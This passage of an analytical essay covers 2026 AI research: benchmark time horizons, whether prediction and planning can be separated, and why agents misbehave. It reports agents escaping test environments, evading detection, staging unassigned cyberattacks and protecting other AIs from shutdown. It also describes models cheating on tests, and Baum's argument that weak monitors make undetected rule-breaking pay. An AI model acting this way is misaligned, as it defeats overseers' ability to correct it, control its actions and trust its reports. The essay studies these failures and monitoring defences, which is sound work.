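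These figures don't separate the causes, because over the same years developers also built larger models, pretrained them on more text and wrote better scaffolds. The differences between subjects are a better clue, since gains from a better general predictor alone would probably be more even. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress is slower where success is hard to define. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

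Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in ordinary work. Naam compares an extrapolation of the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use, all for the length of tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time. The extrapolation for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the gaps fall to 33-fold and 41-fold.

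The two measures cover very different work. A benchmark task is self-contained and has a clear test of success, while an employee's request may be vague or even impossible. The difference fits METR's results on judgment. It suggests that a horizon measured on checkable tasks is a poor guide to general competence, though it doesn't cast doubt on the long tasks that agents have completed.

### Whether the planner came from outside

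The order of events supports the view that prediction can be separated from planning. Developers first built predictors with very broad knowledge and only later made them into agents. The scaffold left the weights unchanged, and deleting the loop turns the agent back into a system that writes text. Developers can also undo outcome training if they keep a copy of the earlier weights. Karnofsky was right that a general system could exist for years mainly as something people consulted.

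The resulting agent is much harder to separate into a predictor and a planner than AIXI is. No one can remove its planner and keep its improved knowledge, because outcome training adjusted the same weights that make its predictions. Reverting to the copy from before this training also loses whatever the model learned from it about repairing programs or proving theorems. Pretraining had already supplied part of the ability to act, since a scaffold can only use commands that the model is able to write.

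Yudkowsky's and Gwern's forecasts of what developers would do have held up better than Karnofsky's. Companies wanted agents, and they found that training models to act also made them better at thinking. But the pretrained models are good evidence that a general predictor is possible without agency, and neither Yudkowsky nor Gwern argued otherwise.

### Why agents misbehaved in 2026

In 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments, tried to avoid detection and coordinated on cyberattacks that nobody had assigned to them. In September, Bengio published a set of hypotheses about why this happened. He says he uses words such as "seek" and "try" as shorthand for how the systems behave, without implying anything about consciousness.

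On his account, a system acquires goals in both stages of training, first by imitating human text and then through reinforcement learning. After training, it keeps acting as if it would still be rewarded, and larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that would be rewarded. He attributes flattery to training on human approval, since raters often prefer agreeable answers to true ones. Self-preservation can emerge without being directly rewarded because it serves almost any goal, and cooperating with other agents is useful whenever their goals overlap.

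He blames reinforcement learning only in part. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he mentions experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from being shut down. It is hard to see what reward this would have earned them, but people often protect others like themselves. If he is right, a model that has only learned to predict text may already show some unwanted drives once a scaffold lets it act.

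The part of the diagnosis that concerns rewards can be made precise. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and pay a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose success is worth 1, an obedient agent succeeds 40 percent of the time, and one that breaks the rule succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the penalty is 2 and the monitor catches a violation with probability $q$, then breaking the rule pays whenever

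$$0.9 - 2q > 0.4, \quad\text{that is, if } q < 0.25.$$

A monitor that catches 30 percent of violations is good enough at first. But if further training makes the agent better at evading the monitor, and the detection rate $q$ falls to 0.1, breaking the rule is worth 0.7 and obeying it 0.4, so the training has made the agent less safe. Baum adds that separate alignment training may not help, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to obey the rules in only one of them.

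Another explanation is that agents often get conflicting instructions and have to guess which matters more. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested this with coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of the seven models cheated to pass the test, in 88 percent of their attempts. With one added sentence stating which instruction had priority, no model cheated in 280 further attempts. In 279 of them, the agent left the test failing and told the user about the conflict.

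This is strong evidence that the models weren't pursuing a passing test at any cost. It doesn't explain why five of them chose the score over the specification when nobody had told them to. Outcome training would produce that default, because it usually rewards passing tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes the general problem, in which developers reward measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as passing tests instead of working code, and models learn strategies that score well without doing what anyone intended. The two Claude models in the experiment followed the specification without being told, so a preference for the score isn't inevitable. Clearer instructions should prevent the cases that come from real ambiguity. They are less promising where an agent understands a prohibition and breaks it anyway, which is the case Baum analyses.

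### Predictors that don't act

Many uses of a predictor require no agent. Gwern describes a model that predicts which chemical compounds might make useful drugs, and doctors then run the trials. A newer use is monitoring agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a predictor could soon improve the monitors that companies already place around agents they don't trust. Such a monitor needs no planner because, like the Scientist AI's guardrail, it only has to estimate harm, not find a better action.

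Whether such a system stays free of agency depends mostly on what people do with it. The developer has to avoid training it with rewards for outcomes, even though this would probably make it more accurate on questions whose answers can be checked. Access also matters, because anyone who can query the model can build a scaffold around it. Anyone who approves its recommendations needs the time and knowledge to reject some of them, or the tool becomes an agent in practice.

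Bengio's rule against selecting predictors by their consequences applies to monitors too. A company that kept whichever monitor let its agents finish the most tasks would tend to end up with one that overlooks violations, because such a monitor interrupts less work.
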